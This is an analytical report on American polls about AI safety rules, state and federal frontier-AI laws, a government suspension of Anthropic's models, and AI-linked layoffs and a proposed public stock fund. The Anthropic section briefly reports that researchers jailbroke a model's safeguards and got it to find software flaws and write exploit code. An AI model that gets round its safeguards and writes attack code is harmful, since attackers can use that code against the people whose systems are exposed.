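Verasight asked how far people supported or opposed three regulations:

- **Disclosure:** AI companies would have to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems.
- **Third-party evaluation:** "independent, third-party evaluators" would have to review those systems before companies deploy them.
- **Power to block:** the federal government could stop the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk".

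| Proposal | Total support | Strong support, all adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 89% | 55% | 47% | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| Third-party evaluation | 89% | 53% | 45% | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| Power to block | 81% | 45% | 41% | 40% | 47% | 52% |

The last four columns show strong support by age. (Verasight's July 13 page has 80% for the power to block, which is another rounding difference.)

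Strong support for disclosure was 16 points higher among people 65 and over than among people under 30. If each group was about a fifth of the sample, the margin of error for that difference is about 9 points, so the gap is very probably real. Including mild support, 83% of people under 30 still backed disclosure, compared with 96% of those 65 and over.

Support for the stock transfer fell with age instead, so hostility to AI companies is unlikely to explain both results. Older people may care more about the dangers of AI, while younger people have longer to benefit from a share of the profits and probably own less stock that could lose value.

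Letting the government block a release is a much bigger step than requiring disclosure, yet support was only eight points lower. The wording may have helped, because it did not specify who would decide that a system poses a risk or how large the risk would have to be. Any powerful AI system poses some risk, so a literal reading would let the government block them all. Most respondents presumably imagined a serious danger and a competent judge.

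### The fears behind the answers

Verasight asked how concerned people were about specific dangers only after asking about regulation, so the list of dangers cannot have raised the 89%.

| Danger | Very concerned | Somewhat | Not at all | Very concerned, 18–29 | Very concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids or other vital systems | 51% | 39% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
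| Help with developing biological or chemical weapons | 48% | 39% | 13% | 34% | 59% |
| AI that humans can no longer control or shut down | 46% | 39% | 15% | 34% | 56% |
| AI speeding up the development of more powerful AI | 43% | 43% | 14% | 29% | 53% |
| The United States falling behind China in AI | 25% | 40% | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The "very concerned" figures are more useful than the combined figures for concern, because two of the three answers count as concern and someone slightly worried had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". The share who are very concerned rises with age for every danger in the table, as does strong support for the regulations. This fits the idea that much of the support comes from fear of these dangers.

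Falling behind China worried people far less than the other dangers, and 49% of those under 30 were not concerned about it at all. Opponents of safety rules often argue that the rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. These answers suggest that argument would have limited appeal, although respondents had not heard anyone make it.

Americans' worry about AI predates the news of June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026), which takes no side on AI policy, surveyed adults on June 22–28 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has barely changed since, even though AI has become far more capable.

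People may worry about AI without giving it much weight when they vote. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine The Argument thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Someone can sincerely "strongly support" a safety rule in a survey and still vote for a politician who opposes it.

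### Who should have the final say?

In Verasight's poll, 49% of respondents thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, 15% thought the companies should, and 35% were not sure. The wording slightly favored the companies, because their option included a reason (that they understand the technology better than regulators do) and the government's did not.

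The "not sure" option explains most of the difference between the 49% who would give the government the final say and the 81% who would let it block a risky system. Among people who took a side on the final say, 77% chose the government.

Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Forty-three percent thought these were mainly meant to benefit the companies, by favoring established firms and blocking competition. This view was most common among people under 30, at 53%. Nine percent of all respondents thought the regulations were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and 33% were unsure.

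Verasight did not describe any of the proposals, so these answers reflect general opinions of the companies more than judgments about particular rules. They still help explain why outside evaluation was as popular as disclosure, since someone who suspects that a company writes rules to suit itself has good reason to want an outsider to check its safety tests.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

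In a question about an ongoing dispute, Verasight asked whom people trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe", the US government or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They were the same underlying system, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners working on cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

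On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including the company's foreign employees. It used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can sell or send abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people was disproportionate. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026)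 noted, so the public had mostly Anthropic's side of the story.

Verasight's respondents answered on June 18 and 19, while both models were still offline. They would have needed to follow the news closely to know even the basic facts, so "not familiar enough" was a sensible answer. Those who did choose preferred the government by two to one, which is more surprising because President Trump was unpopular at the time. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of likely voters disapproved of his job performance.

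On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organizations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had worked with the government "to address risks", according to Fortune (2026). The dispute ended on June 30, when the government lifted the controls, and Fable was back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

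The government had just stopped the use of a model with an unpublished order that took effect immediately. Anthropic opposed that order but supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. People who favored the order and people who agreed with Anthropic could both have answered "support" to the question about blocking releases, so the 81% figure does not show which kind of power the public wants.

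### Adding the other side's argument

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 to test whether support for oversight persists when the question is worded differently. The institute reported that between 59% and 78% chose oversight across eight versions of the question. The report's title suggests that the institute is not neutral, but its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of every question, so readers can judge the wording.

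The 78% figure comes from the least demanding question. Voters chose between "regulatory guardrails", which would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control, and "no regulation", under which users alone would be responsible for illegal activity. The question mentioned the benefits of guardrails but none of the drawbacks, so the report's claim that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached" is wrong for this question.

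Other questions were harder tests of support because respondents saw an argument from each side before answering. The table compares some of these questions with two statements that included no objection.

| Proposal | Objection included? | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | No | 86% | 6% | 9% | 93% |
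| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | No | 84% | 7% | 10% | 92% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Yes | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Yes | 69% | 14% | 17% | 83% |
| Formal safety review before release | Yes | 65% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Yes | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Yes | 55% | 26% | 19% | 68% |

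Support was lower for every proposal that came with an objection. It was lowest for shared international standards, where opponents warned about foreign influence over American companies and about China continuing to develop AI without restrictions. A Fox News (2026) poll in May also found the parties divided, with six in ten Democrats preferring to coordinate with other countries and six in ten Republicans preferring to act independently. By contrast, the AI Policy Institute found 72% support in both parties for mandatory testing before release.

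The objections may explain only part of the difference. Respondents agreed or disagreed with the two statements that came without an objection, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Those statements also described goals, while most of the other questions described particular policies.

The survey is also a weaker test of wording than it appears. The report says that the institute showed some versions to separate random groups, but the published results give smaller sample sizes only for two questions about voting and party, so the same people seem to have answered all eight versions. Someone who has just supported government testing may want to stay consistent when answering the next version. The versions also described different policies, from voluntary testing to a mandatory review, so the range from 59% to 78% does not measure the effect of wording alone. The institute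 recruited all its respondents from opt-in panels, which are the less accurate kind of panel.

### Why almost everyone says yes

Verasight's 89% is close to the results for statements without an objection, probably for the same reason. Its question described the benefit of disclosure but not the drawbacks, so anyone inclined to object had to think of a reason on their own in a few seconds. The proposal also seemed to place no burden on respondents, since companies would do the testing and publishing.

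Disclosure has drawbacks. Tests take time and money, and companies could pass some of the expense on to customers. If publishing a bad result hurts a company, it may test less thoroughly. Detailed results can also help attackers. Anyone who read a full account of the Amazon jailbreak, for example, would have learned how to get past Fable's safeguards.

The AI Policy Institute did not ask about disclosure, but its results allow a rough estimate of how much support would fall if the question included an objection. Among people with a view, support averaged about 92% for its three statements without an objection and 78% for its eight proposals with one. A similar drop of 14 points would reduce Verasight's 89% to about 75%. If 18% of respondents also chose "not sure", about 62% of the whole sample would support disclosure. That would still be a comfortable majority, with a much wider margin than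 the stock transfer would have under similar assumptions.

Voters' answers also depended on the alternative. 63% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the only other option was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the other option was guardrails. Many people seem to want some form of control without being attached to a particular one, so support for disclosure when people are asked about it alone is weak evidence that they prefer it to other safety rules.

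### What state laws already require

Three states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

All three laws distinguish a company's safety framework from its test results. A safety framework is a general plan for deciding which abilities would make a model dangerous, how to test for them and what to do if a test finds one. Test results show how a particular model performed. A company that published an excellent framework but revealed nothing about its latest model would not satisfy the proposal that 89% supported.

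*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish both a safety framework and a report when they release a new model. They must review the framework at least once a year, and the report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, ten times the threshold for AI services in the Sanders bill.

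These duties are narrower than the proposal in the poll. Companies only have to publish a summary covering catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A company's tests for harm to users' mental health, for instance, could stay private. Companies may also black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must generally explain why. When a company uses a powerful model only internally, it sends a summary of the risks to a state office, and the law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

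Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

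| Proposal in the poll | Support | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results | 89% | Summaries of results on catastrophic risks | Similar |
| Third-party evaluation before deployment | 89% | Not required, but companies must disclose how far outsiders took part | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Government power to block a release | 81% | None | None |

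Illinois comes closest to requiring third-party evaluation. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. But a company could release several models between audits, so the requirement doesn't guarantee a review before each release.

State lawmakers have been more cautious than the poll might suggest. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that reflect what companies already do became law. Disclosure fits that pattern, since large developers were already publishing safety documents before California required it. Many of the 89% who supported mandatory disclosure may not have known that it was close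 to existing law.

### The federal position

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to publish safety test results or have outsiders evaluate their models. The main federal policy was *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government assesses the model's hacking abilities through a classified process, so the public does not see the results.

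The order also states that its section on AI releases does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models. Ten days later, the government used export controls to shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partial release that followed as the start of government control over which models companies can release. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Washington had asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In practice, the government already had some power to block models, but no law written for that purpose.

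Two drafts in Congress would go further. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the act would turn most of the state requirements into federal law and make large developers hire a licensed independent auditor every six months. In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), a federal standard may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

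Both drafts would also override state laws. The House version would override only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years, but those laws probably include much of what California, New York and Illinois have passed. The AI Policy Institute calls overriding state laws the least popular idea it tested, because only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. But another 50% said that states should be allowed to regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation", and only 20% wanted states to set their own rules with no such limit. Many voters might therefore accept replacing state rules with federal safety rules, as both drafts would.

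## Do layoffs and AI spending explain the support?

Fear of job losses probably explains some of the support for the stock transfer, but Verasight's results do not show how much. News coverage tied the support to technology companies cutting staff while spending more on AI. Those companies announced far more job cuts in early 2026 than a year before. But most respondents said AI companies had made no difference to their own finances, and Verasight did not ask about AI spending.

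### The explanation in the press

The Next Web reported that technology companies made nearly a third of the country's layoffs between January and June 2026, and that employers increasingly blamed AI. Meanwhile, the same companies were raising their capital spending, mostly on data centers and chips. The Next Web argues that layoffs alongside record investment make people receptive to public ownership. A TechRadar headline likewise described a "surge in support" as AI job losses mounted.

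The argument is plausible. Someone who sees a rich company lay off thousands of people and then spend billions on chips might well conclude that companies are funding AI at workers' expense and that workers deserve a share of it. For this to explain the 69%, though, the public would have to notice the layoffs, and the people who noticed would have to be more likely than others to support the transfer.

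### Nearly a third of which layoffs?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps people who lose their jobs find new ones, counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month. It counted 443,604 in the first half of 2026, of which 139,156, or 31%, were at technology companies (*June 2026 Challenger Report*, 2026).

Technology accounts for nearly a third of announced job cuts, not of all US layoffs, and announced cuts are a small part of all job losses. Joseph Briggs, who leads the global economics team at Goldman Sachs Research, said on a company podcast that about 29 million American jobs disappear in a normal year and about 30 million new ones appear. At that rate, technology's announced cuts were about 1% of the jobs lost in six months. The comparison is rough because employers may carry out announced cuts much later or not at all. CME Group (2026) advises caution with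 the monthly count of announced cuts, partly because it does not separate them by how soon they will happen.

The total was also lower than a year earlier.

| Announced cuts, January to June | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 76,214 | 139,156 | +83% |
| Government | 288,628 | 17,790 | −94% |
| All other employers | 379,466 | 286,658 | −24% |
| **Total** | **744,308** | **443,604** | **−40%** |

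Technology's share of all cuts rose from 10% to 31%, partly because the large federal cuts of 2025 had ended. Excluding government cuts, its share still rose from 17% to 33%. The rise in technology layoffs was therefore real, but it came while most other employers were announcing fewer cuts.

Respondents could not have heard the half-year figure, because Challenger, Gray & Christmas published it on July 1, after polling ended. They could have heard about the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for May, which came out two weeks before the poll. Employers announced 97,006 cuts that month, the most in any May since 2020, and AI was the leading reason they gave for the third month in a row. Technology already accounted for 31% of the year's cuts.

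### How many cuts did employers blame on AI?

Employers cited AI for 101,743 of the cuts they announced in the first half of the year, or 23%. The separate count for technology companies includes cuts for any reason, such as the loss of a big customer.

Employers may have blamed AI for more layoffs than it caused. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* mentions skeptics who doubt that AI is the sole cause. It also says that some companies' shares have risen after a turn to AI, including a rise of about 600% for the shoe company Allbirds. Investors would usually rather hear that a company is automating than that its sales are falling.

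But the count of announced layoffs also misses jobs that AI eliminates through hiring freezes or by companies not replacing people who leave, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, Angelo (2026) describes a survey that tried to capture more of these losses by asking 750 chief financial officers about their plans. Of these, 44% expected to make some AI-related cuts, and the researchers estimated that companies would eliminate about 502,000 jobs because of AI in 2026.

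Employers had publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts by the end of November, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is less than a third of the researchers' estimate of 502,000. Companies may have made most of the cuts without announcing them, or may not have followed through. Even the full estimate would be only 0.4% of all jobs, so few Americans are likely to have lost a job to AI in the year of the poll.

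### Could job cuts pay for AI?

A company that cuts a job saves the salary, benefits and stock, and can spend the money on chips instead. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work.

But the savings are small compared with the spending. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026. If each technology job costs an employer $300,000 a year, which is probably too high, cutting 139,156 of them would save about $42 billion a year, or 4% of the investment. The saving in 2026 would be smaller, because many of the cuts came partway through the year and severance pay would offset some of it. To save $1 trillion a year, companies would have to eliminate more than three million such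 jobs.

Layoffs could do more to protect profits. Companies subtract most wages from profits immediately but spread the cost of a data center over the years they expect to use it. If $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years, it reduces profits by $200 billion a year, and savings of $42 billion would offset about a fifth of that. An executive who wants to keep profits up during a building boom therefore has a reason to cut staff, even though the savings could not pay for the data centers.

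The companies cutting jobs are also not always the ones building data centers. Angelo's examples include Block, a payments company that dismissed more than 4,000 people, and Atlassian, a software company that cut 10% of its jobs, but neither is a big builder. The Next Web's point about "the same companies" fits Meta much better, because Meta is a big builder and was reportedly planning to cut 20% of its jobs.

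AI spending also creates jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 more than the trend since 2022, while companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. This does not mean that AI has added jobs overall, because the layoff count leaves out people whom companies never hired. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to get one.

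### Fifteen million jobs over ten years

The Next Web supports its account with a forecast by Briggs that more than 9% of the labor force, about 15 million workers, could lose their jobs over a decade. He assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15% once companies have fully adopted it, then applies the past relationship between productivity and job losses. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, each 1% productivity gain from technology raises job destruction by 0.5% to 0.6% over the next two years. Multiplying 15 by 0.6 gives 9%, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives 7.5%, or about 12.5 million workers.

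Five months earlier, in January, Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would displace only 6% to 7% of workers (Fortune, 2026), assuming the same 15% rise in productivity. The forecast therefore seems to have risen because Goldman now expects a given gain in productivity to displace more workers.

Spread over ten years, the 15 million job losses Briggs forecasts come to 1.5 million a year, which would add about 5% to the 29 million jobs that disappear each year anyway. He thinks new jobs will absorb these workers, and that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point in any year. The Next Web left this out, which makes the forecast sound much worse than it is.

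Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is less sure that enough new jobs will appear. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, summarizes him as saying that 10% job displacement within a decade is likely. In the interview itself, Acemoglu said that 10% of tasks or jobs "can be done by AI" within ten years, which is a weaker claim because a company may keep people in jobs that AI can do. Neil Thompson, also of MIT, explains on the Goldman Sachs podcast that to replace a worker, the company has to give the AI all the information it needs, which is often difficult, and the system has to cost less than the worker.

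| Forecast | Size | Period | Allows for new jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, January 2026 | 6–7% of jobs displaced | While companies adopt AI | No |
| Briggs, June 2026 | 9% of workers displaced | Ten years | No |
| Acemoglu, June 2026 | Net loss of less than 2–4% | Five years | Yes |
| Acemoglu, July 2026 | AI able to do 10% of tasks or jobs | Ten years | Not a forecast of losses |

Acemoglu's forecast of 2% to 4% is in one way gloomier than Briggs's 9%, because it is a net loss after new jobs are counted. Briggs counts everyone who has to change jobs and expects almost all of them to find another. Acemoglu also warns that the losses could grow over 10 to 15 years if companies keep designing AI to replace workers rather than help them.

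beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Verasight's respondents were far more pessimistic, with 72% expecting fewer job opportunities.

### Doubts and warnings from the industry

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that an AI "jobs apocalypse" is unlikely, according to The Next Web. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected predictions of mass job losses. Both men lead companies that the Sanders bill would probably cover, so they have an interest in calming the public.

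The Next Web suggests that if Altman is right, a policy based on expected mass job losses addresses the wrong problem. That would weaken one of Sanders's arguments, but his claim that companies built AI from the public's work does not depend on job losses. Altman's doubts also do little to explain the poll, since people can support a policy out of a fear that proves wrong.

Other AI executives have encouraged that fear. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted that AI will take 40% to 50% of entry-level positions within a couple of years. Acemoglu called this unrealistic. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that office jobs would last about 18 more months, according to Angelo. Respondents who had never met anyone replaced by AI could still have heard its developers say this would happen soon.

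### Did the economists endorse a fund?

On July 13, the day after CNBC reported the poll result, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement about AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organizers. Within two days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures.

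The full text, which Axios (2026) reprinted, is three paragraphs long. It warns that AI could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, with large-scale job losses and big gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward helping people. It does not mention a wealth fund, a tax, public ownership or any other specific policy.

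Axios thinks the organizers won wide agreement by keeping the text vague. The signers included Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, who are unlikely to agree on taking half of a company's stock. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and they probably wouldn't back a bill to take half of their employers' stock.

Some signers wanted more. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, told Guggenheim that the statement was too weak because it set no principle for the government to follow. He proposed the principle that companies should design AI to assist workers. Agrawal came closest to Sanders's concerns when he warned in the press release that AI could severely concentrate wealth, but he did not propose a fund either. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, a critic of the statement, thought the signers were already asking for too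 much, because policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing.

Steering AI toward helping workers is a way to prevent job losses, while a public fund would share the profits whether or not people lost their jobs. An economist could support one without the other. The statement also came out more than three weeks after the poll, so it cannot have influenced the answers.

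### Jobs since July

Technology layoffs slowed after the first half of the year. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 178,450 announced technology cuts through November, out of 692,510 in total. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves 39,294 technology cuts from July through November. That is 16% of all cuts announced in those months, about half the first-half share.

Job cuts that employers blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI. If layoffs drive support for the stock transfer, support might have dipped in the fall and recovered at the end of the year, but nobody appears to have asked the question again to find out.

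Layoffs may be the wrong measure, though, because companies can also shrink by hiring fewer people. Lichtenberg reports that as of June, Goldman Sachs estimated from a model that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. In December the bank also found weaker job growth and higher unemployment in the parts of the economy that used more AI. This does not prove AI was the cause, since those industries could have been struggling for other reasons.

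Young people seem to have suffered most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in a revised version that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in August, found no widespread displacement but an AI employment gap of 19% for young workers. The overall job market was weak but not disastrous. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, and employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

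Layoff counts leave out graduates who cannot find a first job, but these graduates have as much reason as dismissed workers to resent AI companies. An explanation that includes them fits the poll better than the one in the press, because support for the transfer was highest among people under 30.

### What respondents said about jobs and money

Respondents worried much more about jobs in general than about their own. While 72% agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities and 47% were very concerned about job loss, only 19% felt a great deal of anxiety about AI's effect on employment and job security. A third felt that much anxiety about privacy.

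Some of the gap comes from the answer choices. "Very concerned" was the strongest of three options, while "a great deal of anxiety" was the strongest of four, so people with fairly strong feelings had a milder option on the anxiety question.

Verasight also asked directly how AI companies had affected respondents' personal finances, and 25% said the companies had made them worse, 12% said better, and 63% said they had made no difference. Far more people said that President Trump's policies (58%) or congressional Republicans (54%) had made them worse off. The question listed big technology companies separately, with Amazon, Google and Meta as examples, and 31% said these had made their finances worse. That item is closer to the press explanation, because those companies do much of the spending on data centers.

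Arithmetic limits how much of the support each worry can explain. The table assumes, as an extreme case, that everyone in a group supported the transfer when Verasight left out Sanders's name. The last column shows how much support would then have to come from the rest of the sample for total support to reach 69%.

| Group | Share of respondents | Support needed among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
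| Expect fewer job opportunities | 72% | None |
| Very concerned about job loss | 47% | 42% |
| Say AI companies worsened their finances | 25% | 59% |
| Feel a great deal of anxiety about employment | 19% | 62% |

Financial harm from AI companies cannot be the main reason for the result, because even if everyone harmed supported the transfer, a clear majority of everyone else must have supported it too. The same is true of strong anxiety about employment. A general expectation that jobs will disappear could explain all of the support or none of it.

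### Does worry about jobs rise and fall with support?

Verasight broke down the answers by age, which allows a rough test. The first row of the table shows average support for the transfer across the two versions of the question.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the stock transfer | 75% | 69% | 64% | 60% |
| Expect fewer job opportunities | 72% | 72% | 71% | 72% |
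| Very concerned about job loss | 44% | 45% | 50% | 47% |
| Some or a great deal of anxiety about employment | 59% | 52% | 47% | 39% |
| Say AI companies worsened their finances | 30% | 28% | 24% | 20% |

Support falls steadily with age, but the expectation of fewer jobs hardly changes, so it cannot explain why younger people were more supportive. Anxiety about employment and complaints about personal finances do fall with age, which is consistent with the idea that people who felt threatened were more likely to want a share of the companies.

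Four age groups are weak evidence, however, because many other things also change with age. Young people were more likely to blame Trump's policies for their finances (72%, compared with 52% of people 65 and over), and they probably own less stock. Their complaints about AI companies could be part of a wider unhappiness with the economy. About 60% of people 65 and over also supported the transfer, though most of them have presumably retired and have no jobs of their own to protect. Headlines that called the respondents workers or employees left out this group.

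### Fairness, distrust and the appeal of a payment

People could support the transfer without thinking about layoffs. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders makes an argument about humanity's collective knowledge that is based on fairness, not jobs. In the Collective Intelligence Project's international survey, more people chose shared knowledge than lost jobs as a reason for sharing AI wealth. That survey was not representative, but it is the only one of these polls with direct evidence on motives.

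Ben Leff, Verasight's chief executive, did not attribute the result to layoffs either. He told CNBC that the public sees such funds as a way to return the AI industry's gains to society, according to The Next Web. In the statement that Tilo quotes, he spoke of oversight, transparency and a share in the benefits. Leff has access to all the answers, but he cited no breakdown to support his comments, which read as an interpretation.

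Distrust of AI companies' motives may be another reason for the support, particularly among people under 30. Someone who distrusts the companies could favor public ownership as a way to control them, even without expecting any money from it.

Others may have liked the idea of being paid. Verasight did not mention payments, but a fund "owned by the American public" sounds as if it might make some. Just Capital found that 65% of Americans want everyone to benefit financially from AI companies' wealth. If money were the main attraction, people with low incomes would probably be the most supportive. Verasight weighted its sample by income but did not publish support by income.

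These reasons can overlap with fear for jobs. Someone who expects to lose work to AI may want a yearly payment as a kind of insurance and may also think it fair. On the day polling began, Sanders combined the arguments by telling reporters about predictions of massive job loss while presenting a plan to share the companies' wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported.

People worried only about jobs would be more likely to support retraining or help for dismissed workers, which did better than public ownership in CSAIP's survey of 79 policies. A stock transfer does not directly help someone who has just lost a job, so its popularity in Verasight's poll suggests that many supporters also had another reason, most likely a belief that the public deserves a share.

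### How Verasight could test the explanation

Showing that layoffs increased support would require an earlier poll with the same question, and there is none. Verasight could already check whether worried people are more supportive, because every respondent answered the questions about jobs and finances as well as one version of the stock question. It could publish support among the 47% who were very concerned about job loss and among everyone else. With both versions combined, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5 points, so the survey is large enough to detect all but a small one.

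A large difference could partly reflect party, since Democrats may worry more about jobs and also like Sanders's plan for other reasons. Verasight would have to compare worried and unworried people within each party to check this. A breakdown by employment could also show whether people who were out of work or looking for a first job were more supportive than people with secure jobs or pensions.

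Verasight would need a new experiment to test the claim about spending. It could tell a random half of a new sample that technology companies had cut 139,156 jobs in six months while investment in AI was on track to reach $1 trillion, then ask everyone about the stock transfer. If support were no higher in that half, layoffs and spending would be a poor explanation for the 69% support.

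## How does the 50% transfer compare with other plans for public ownership?

The transfer in Verasight's question would be far larger than any stake the Trump administration has taken or any AI company has offered. Sanders estimates that his fund would hold $7 trillion in stock. The administration has announced $26.7 billion in company investments since January 2025, about 0.4% of the fund's estimated value. Sam Altman of OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5% of his company, worth about $42.6 billion. These smaller plans would disrupt AI companies much less, but they would raise too little to pay Americans a noticeable amount.

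The table shows what each plan could mean for one person, assuming 340 million Americans and a yearly payout of 5%, the limit in the Sanders bill. The second row uses an estimate from The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America’s Future?* for 5% stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta.

| Plan | Value of the stock | Value per American | Yearly payout per American |
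|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| 5% of six AI companies | $800 billion | $2,350 | $118 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| The Trump administration's deals | $26.7 billion | $79 | $4 |

The last row shows what the government put into the stakes, not their current value. Counting the largest stake, in the chipmaker Intel, at its early November value would raise the total to about $42 billion, still less than 1% of Sanders's figure.

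Verasight's respondents could only support or oppose the largest plan. Some of the 69% who supported it might have preferred a smaller stake, and some opponents might have accepted one.

### Stakes the government negotiates

Trump ordered his Treasury and Commerce departments to design a sovereign wealth fund in early 2025, but the plan stalled. Separate agencies began taking stakes in companies instead. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, keeps a public list of these deals because the government does not. CFR's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* counts 30 of them: 17 through the Commerce Department, seven through Defense, six through the government's development bank and two through Energy. (These add up to 32, presumably because some deals involved two agencies.)

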